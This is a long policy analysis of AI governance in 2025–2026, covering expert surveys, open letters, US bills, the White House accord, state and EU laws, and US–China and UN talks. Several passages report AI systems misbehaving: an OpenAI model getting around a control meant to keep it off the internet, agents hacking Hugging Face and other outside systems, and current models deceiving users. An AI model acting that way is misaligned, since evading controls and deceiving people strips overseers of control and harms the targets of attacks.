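AI researchers and the American public disagree about competition with China and about whom to trust with AI, which matters for treaties. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was to manage various problems over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers gave the risks of competition between the United States and China an average of 1.77, while the American public had given them 2.52 a year earlier. The public also rated the US military among the organisations it most trusted to shape AI. Researchers had little trust in their countries' militaries and more in scientific bodies and international organisations. They might therefore accept an international inspectorate more readily than voters would.

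*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that researchers were clearly more opposed than the public to a government ban on AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement with a ban, researchers averaged −0.91 and the public −0.13, which is close to neutral. Researchers agreed (0.79) that developers should implement safeguards now, but were neutral (−0.09) on whether governments should pass regulation now. This shows that researchers can want precautions without wanting the government to impose them, though the result can't be applied directly to superintelligence, which is a different subject from AI with feelings.

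### What signatures can show

Campaigners often cite open letters as evidence of what experts think. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduced such a statement with the words "Experts agree". A list of signatures shows that the signers agree, but not how many of their colleagues do, because people can't sign against a letter and nobody counts those who read it and declined. The company employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures in one version and 1,386 in a later one. The increase could mean that concern was growing, or only that more people had heard of the letter.

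Signers may also mean different things by signing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that the proposal in *Pacing the Frontier* would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". He could sign the letter and oppose most of the bills that cite it without contradicting himself.

Surveys have part of the same problem, because people choose whether to answer them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, one of about 20,000 people invited to take the AI Impacts survey, declined. But people can at least disagree in a survey, and its organisers know how many people they asked.

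A letter establishes a minimum number of informed people who will sign a request, and in this case they included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. It also lets worried employees see that others are worried. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. An engineer who would never raise the subject alone may do so after seeing her own chief scientist on the list.

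### Extinction and present harms

The 2023 letters also exposed a dispute among experts about which dangers deserve attention. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) collects objections from researchers who study AI's effects on society. They complained that the signatories ignored humanitarian and environmental harms already under way, and some accused company leaders of trying to shut out competitors. Others pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. That was a fair criticism of those executives, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

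Advocates seem more sharply divided than researchers in general over whether to focus on AI's present harms or on larger accidents. In a late 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, also cited in *Measuring the Machine*, 36% considered an AI catastrophe on the level of nuclear war plausible. Researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 rated both bias in criminal justice and the failure of critical AI systems among the most important problems to manage, so most of them evidently saw no need to choose between the two kinds of risk.

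The two camps could support some of the same rules. Transparency would help investigators looking for discrimination as well as those looking for dangerous capabilities. Two-thirds of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, a principle that would cover both a biased hiring tool and an agent that attacks a hospital. Even among the security practitioners, 52% wanted a red line against AI in mass surveillance, which has long concerned people who study present harms.

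Experts who worry about different harms from AI have less reason to agree on a halt than on transparency or liability laws. Halting the development of more powerful models would not stop the misinformation and discrimination that existing ones cause. A halt might appeal to people who worry about the power of a few large companies, but many of them would rather spread that power by making models public. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey wanted advanced models to be open-source, although the question did not define the term. Publishing them would undermine a halt, because anyone with enough chips can train a published model further. Those researchers could agree with people who fear extinction on a transparency or liability law, but disagree with them on whether a company may publish its next model.

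## Why majorities have not produced binding law

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an AI safety agreement at the White House, but nobody has the power to enforce it. The same day, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory.

The agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it alongside Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

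1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody has fixed the faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

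None of the four principles limits how capable a model may become or how quickly, and each company's own board has the final say over it. Zuckerberg told reporters that the executives had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies already followed several of its practices, and that the OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face had got around a control meant to keep it off the internet. Internal checks also depend on executives heeding warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began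 hacking outside systems, as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes.

The blocked bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection is enough to defeat. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. The bill would also require frontier developers to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days,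 or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His objection stopped Warner from passing the bill without a scheduled debate and vote, but the Senate's leaders could still have scheduled them. They chose not to, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported the bill.

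### The Sanders–Casar bill

Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had unveiled a much stronger bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would permanently prohibit superintelligence, defined as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issues safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying such systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

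Before anyone could lift the pause, Congress would have to create the department, which would then have to hire experts and write its rules. That would probably take more than a year. Afterwards, companies would have to submit plans before beginning development, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

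The second half of the bill's definition closely resembles the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and neither can be tested safely. The treaty relies on limits on computation, whereas Sanders and Casar would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These characteristics are easier to test for, but the ban may cover too much. Current models still deceive users, so a strict reading could outlaw products that companies already sell. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

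Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse it, though it had called for an enforceable deal with China. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had almost no chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even without that obstacle, it would have had to compete with milder bills for the votes of people worried about AI. When pollsters offered safety standards as an alternative to a ban, most Americans chose the standards.

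### Voters with other priorities

Politicians can ignore a majority that will not punish them for it. CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. Members evidently did not fear losing their seats for going home without a law. They seem to have been right, as the AI policy newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

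Politicians with longer horizons behaved differently. In September, Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible 2028 presidential candidates, each took steps to regulate AI. That suggests they expect the issue to matter more by the election.

### Organised interests

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the classic account of why large groups often lose to small ones. A voter who campaigns for AI safety gives up her own weekends but shares any benefit with millions of people who stayed at home, so most people in her position stay at home too. An AI company can estimate what it would lose from a delay before every release, and can pay lobbyists to prevent it.

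An executive order of June 2026 fits this account well. In it, Trump asked companies to give the government early access to their models. He had postponed an earlier version, and the voluntary review period shrank from 90 days to 30 before he signed. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the change "the AI industry's latest victory".

Other evidence fits Olson's theory less well. The theory makes it hard to explain why any broad movement succeeds, and advocates of AI limits now have several well-funded organisations. The industry is also divided. Amodei has asked Congress for binding rules, while Huang thinks no new laws are necessary. Companies that favour regulation can also delay a bill. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report from Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. The report relied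 on unnamed sources and does not establish whether Anthropic found the bill too strict or too weak.

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), is the best-known statistical evidence on organised interests. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in federal policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They then estimated how far the outcome depended on the views of people with middle incomes, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups. The middle group's views seemed to matter when considered alone, but the estimated effect of those views fell almost to zero once they accounted for the other two factors. The government made about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people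 supported, compared with 45% of those that four in five supported.

Critics dispute what this means. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on about 90% of the questions. That much agreement makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, adds that the original model explains very little of the variation in outcomes and that its method could have missed real influence by ordinary citizens.

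This criticism is persuasive, and it limits how much the study can explain about AI. Support for AI rules is so broad that affluent Americans probably share it, in which case their influence should help the rules pass. A simpler figure from Gilens and Page is more useful because it does not depend on separating the groups. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it within four years only 43% of the time. Most of the polls showing large majorities for AI rules date from 2025 and 2026, so the lack of a federal law is not strong evidence that the AI industry has unusual power.

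### Campaign money

Both sides also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

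The side with less money seems to have done better in the midterms. Transformer concluded that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups in favour of AI safety did well. One reason may be that the safety groups were promoting a position most voters already held. But the election results don't show whether money influenced politicians beforehand. Fear of a hostile advertising campaign could keep a legislator quiet about AI even if nobody ever spends money against her.

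### Too many places to stop a bill

A federal law needs a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In practice, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Committee chairs can decline to take up a bill, and each chamber's leaders can decline to schedule it. A minority opposed to limits on AI can therefore usually block them by prevailing at any one of these stages.

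In September 2026, opponents or doubters held most of these positions. Johnson left the White House lunch without committing himself to any legislation. Trump opposed regulation, and Cruz chaired the relevant Senate committee. On 30 September, Cruz blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). But he had also sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It was the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's selective list of federal AI legislation, updated in August (Steptoe, 2026). Congress can pass a law about AI when it addresses a specific harm and the chairman of the relevant committee supports it.

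Supporters of limits also split their efforts among several bills. Warner had already introduced a stricter one, which PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes. In July, representatives from both parties had proposed emergency shutdown powers, announced in the Office of Representative Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

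| Bill | Sponsors | Main provision | Progress by 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Homeland Security could order emergency action against dangerous AI systems | Introduced |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner (Democrat) | Developers give the National Security Agency their model weights 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day | Introduced |
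| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz (Democrats) | Enforceable standards and access 45 days before release | Blocked by Cruz |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban, and a pause until new rules exist | Unveiled |
| Catastrophic risk bill | Thune, Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Under negotiation | Talks stalled |

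The last of these had the best prospects, because John Thune leads the Senate majority and could put it to a vote. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that no other bill had a chance before 2027. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far it should go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the election.

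### The fight over state laws

Disagreement over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, makes all the other disagreements harder to resolve. Cruz and the Trump administration want to preempt state AI laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would burden American companies in their race with China. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended a moratorium on state AI laws as a matter of national security, StateScoop reported.

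Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. The Senate rejected a moratorium on them by 99 votes to 1, according to Senator Warner's office. Cruz promised to revive the moratorium within months, Biometric Update reported, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Democratic senators have introduced a bill to repeal the order so that states do not lose federal funds for passing such laws, Maui Now reported.

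The 99–1 vote is the clearest case of Congress siding with people who want AI rules, but it only left the states free to act. It also complicates a federal deal, because Republicans such as Cruz have little reason to accept a federal standard that leaves state laws in place, and Democrats would gain little by trading existing state laws for a weak federal one. Amodei's proposal, a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas, would satisfy the Democrats but give Cruz little of what he wants.

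### Why companies don't slow down anyway

Companies that say they want to slow down could train their next models more slowly without waiting for Congress, but any company that did so alone would lose ground to its competitors. They might all prefer that everyone slow down, yet each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. This explains why a sincere executive might ask for a law that would restrict her own company.

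Investors add to the pressure. Basu reports that Anthropic, in the leaked prospectus for its share sale, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of the share price. Companies still have a choice, because American law gives directors wide discretion over how to run them. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who expect a return too.

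Companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Safety is a poor defence, as a society of engineers found in 1978 when the Supreme Court ruled against its ban on members competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

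On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). This will be hard to prove, because rivals are allowed to hold the same opinion and to ask the government jointly for a law, so the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to act. If a court did find an agreement, the companies could owe three times the damages, enough to make their lawyers cautious about any meeting on the subject.

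Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can generally share research on how to test a model without breaking the law. A joint cap on the size of their training runs would carry far more legal risk. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Exemptions can protect agreements that raise prices or keep out new competitors, and a cap on training might do both. Guidance would not fully protect companies, because even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, chatbot subscribers still could.

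A 1984 law partly protects joint research ventures from antitrust liability. Courts must weigh the ventures' benefits, and if the companies notify the government, damages are limited to the actual loss. Similar protection for safety agreements would reduce the legal risk without removing it, but it would take another act of Congress, which would face the same obstacles as other AI bills. In the meantime, antitrust law is a good reason for companies not to agree on a common limit, but it is not a reason for any company to refuse to slow down by itself.

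### Where binding rules have passed

Some states have passed binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a similar law. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, which removes several obstacles present in Washington.

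Governors weakened or rejected earlier versions of these laws. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature first approved a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that provision away. The enacted laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. The legislators behind all three laws evidently don't think this is enough. In September they asked companies to agree, with independent verification, to pace development until safety research catches up, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026).

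The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and, if necessary, order a model off the European market. These limits are binding, but they do not cap how capable models can become or set a pace for their development.

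An amendment in force since July 2026 postpones other parts of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Those duties concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions more than frontier models, so critics overstate the delay when they call it a retreat from controlling advanced AI. Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has also banned AI tools for making fake nude images of people. European lawmakers, like those in Washington, found it easier to forbid an obvious abuse than to impose broad duties on an industry.

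### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. A month before the election, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) found industry leaders bracing for that outcome. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, and Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor.

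Transformer judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Bills still need 60 votes in the Senate after the election, though some Republicans are open to mandatory rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri has called for compulsory testing before release and, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, has pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trump can still veto any bill. He might accept one that made the accord's audits compulsory, because the text he signed states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A bill to slow development would pass only if Trump changed his mind or two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto.

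## What governments have agreed to so far

No international agreement limits how capable an AI model may become or how fast a company may improve one. Governments have signed many agreements about AI, but these are mostly promises to talk, test models and warn each other. The closest they have come to a joint ban is an understanding about AI in war. American officials reported it in November 2026 after a meeting with China, but China's official account of the meeting did not mention it.

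### Declarations before 2026

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to defining, before the next one, the level at which a model's risks would be severe. Sixteen companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

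The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and does not restrict how powerful a model can be.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The talks got further in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*,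 reports. (Officials from both had in fact met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.)

In public, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before Xi's visit to the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Within hours, Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

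The summit produced two agreements on AI. According to a White House fact sheet summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries will hold regular talks on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, as agents broke into several companies' systems this summer, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

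Trump spoke against cooperating with China on AI the same weekend, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) shows that he was still refusing on 2 October, after he had announced the voluntary accord with American companies. His refusal doesn't necessarily conflict with the summit, because he objected to opening up American technology, and a country can warn its rival about accidents without doing that.

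### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump's tone had softened by early November, when Reuters published *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, on 19 November, he met Xi again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so they may not have been discussing systems more capable than people. On 20 November Trump said the two countries would do "some joint guardrails", but he didn't specify any.

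Bessent was more specific that day, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A longer quotation from him in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) contains two different rules. One covers "any military decisions", while the other is that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The second would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a minor skirmish. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

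The Chinese account does not mention guardrails or military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on the evening of the meeting, records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, it reports only Xi's view that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

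Xinhua published its account before Bessent spoke, so it is not a denial of what he said. The leaders may have agreed on a military rule that Beijing chose not to publicise, or Xi may have repeated his usual phrase about human control and the Americans may have taken it to be about weapons. China has confirmed a commitment of this kind before. In November 2024, both governments' summaries recorded that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Until Beijing also confirms the Shenzhen understanding, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

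### What China says it wants

In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Earlier that month, on 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

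In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies don't dominate it.

One reading is that Beijing is preparing to accept limits. Qiushi's editors screen what they publish, so party officials can evidently now treat loss of control as a serious problem without getting into trouble. A national law would also give China the standards and inspectors it would need to carry out any international agreement.

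The sceptical reading is that China is behind in the race and so gains if the United States slows down. China's new organisation also does not exist to restrict anyone. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg takes as a criticism of American controls on chip exports. Loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in Washington. The United States tightened them again just before Shenzhen.

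Both readings fit what China has published. The essay is good evidence that the fear is genuine, since the party didn't need to tell its own members that AI might end humanity just to embarrass Washington. But it is poor evidence of whether China would accept inspections, because a government that fears losing control of AI can decide to supervise its own companies more closely without involving foreigners. China has not publicly offered to cap its own models or let outsiders check them, and an offer to do either while the chip controls remained in place would be much harder to dismiss. American officials have made no such offer either. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two governments that each see the other as the obstacle.

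### The Paris Call

Other governments have put more in writing. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway, joined by leaders from 18 other countries and the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later 21 countries had joined, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

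Fewer governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, but companies signed it too. Its first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the text published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer lists Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

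The most substantial promise comes from the developers, who commit to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This covers more than a test at release would, but they do not say what would oblige them to use the mechanisms. They will support evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that admits no outside evaluators today could claim to be complying. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments made one firmer promise, to offer whistleblowers confidential channels they can use without fear of retaliation.

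Even the published versions of the declaration differ. France's and the Netherlands' versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from an otherwise identical sentence. Governments would have to settle such a discrepancy before signing a treaty, but here it has no practical effect because nothing in the declaration depends on the word.

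CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The text contains neither thresholds nor a new institution, although all five of the other original governments had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which mentioned both. Weaker wording may have been necessary to get the companies to sign. Britain hopes to take international standards to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026)). The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

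### The United Nations

The heads of AI companies have also addressed the UN. On 23 September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Amodei repeated his proposal to begin with a ban on narrow, dangerous uses, and said that governments should then build ways to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks that a few companies and countries controlling AI is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them in its defence, so it used an open Chinese model. Many governments without a frontier company have reason to share his concern about who controls AI.

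At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

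Guterres can propose a framework but cannot make anyone join it, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, long before the deadline. The UN has two new bodies that could do preparatory work: a scientific panel, which gives all countries the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country can take part. For many of the countries at the Barbados summit, too little AI is a more immediate problem than too much, and the summit's declaration mostly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of shared chips.

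### What the texts contain

A binding limit would have to specify a prohibited act, a threshold, a way to check compliance and a consequence for violators. The Guterres framework is still a proposal, but the table includes it for comparison.

| Text | Prohibited act | Threshold | Means of checking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | None | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Developing a model whose risks exceed the threshold | Each company sets its own | Mainly the companies' own reports | None |
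| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | None | Mentioned, not set | A possible new institution | A meeting of states |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | None | National authorities, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" | None beyond national law |
| Shenzhen, American account | Autonomous AI in major military actions | "Major", undefined | None | None |
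| Shenzhen, Chinese account | None | None | None | None |
| Guterres's proposal, November 2026 | None yet | None yet | Independent oversight | None yet |

The most specific promise about developing AI came from companies, not governments, two years ago. The only prohibition a government has reported since then concerns how armies use AI, so it would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

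States can agree on AI rules and on how to check and enforce them, as the European Union's 27 members did in the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, lets the European Commission evaluate such models, and backs its rules with fines. But the members already had a common parliament and court, which took decades to build, and the United States and China share no such institutions.

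### Why vague texts come first

Leaving out the threshold lets governments sign while they still disagree. Trump and Xi can both endorse human control of AI, because Trump need not read it as a commitment to slow down and Xi can read it as supervision by the Chinese state. If they had to agree on a number, one of them would have to give something up. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that non-binding agreements also suit problems that governments do not yet understand well, because governments can adjust the terms as they learn. Nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous, so a cautious negotiator has a legitimate reason not to specify one. Vague texts are also quicker to issue, since the White House can publish a fact sheet overnight, while a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate.

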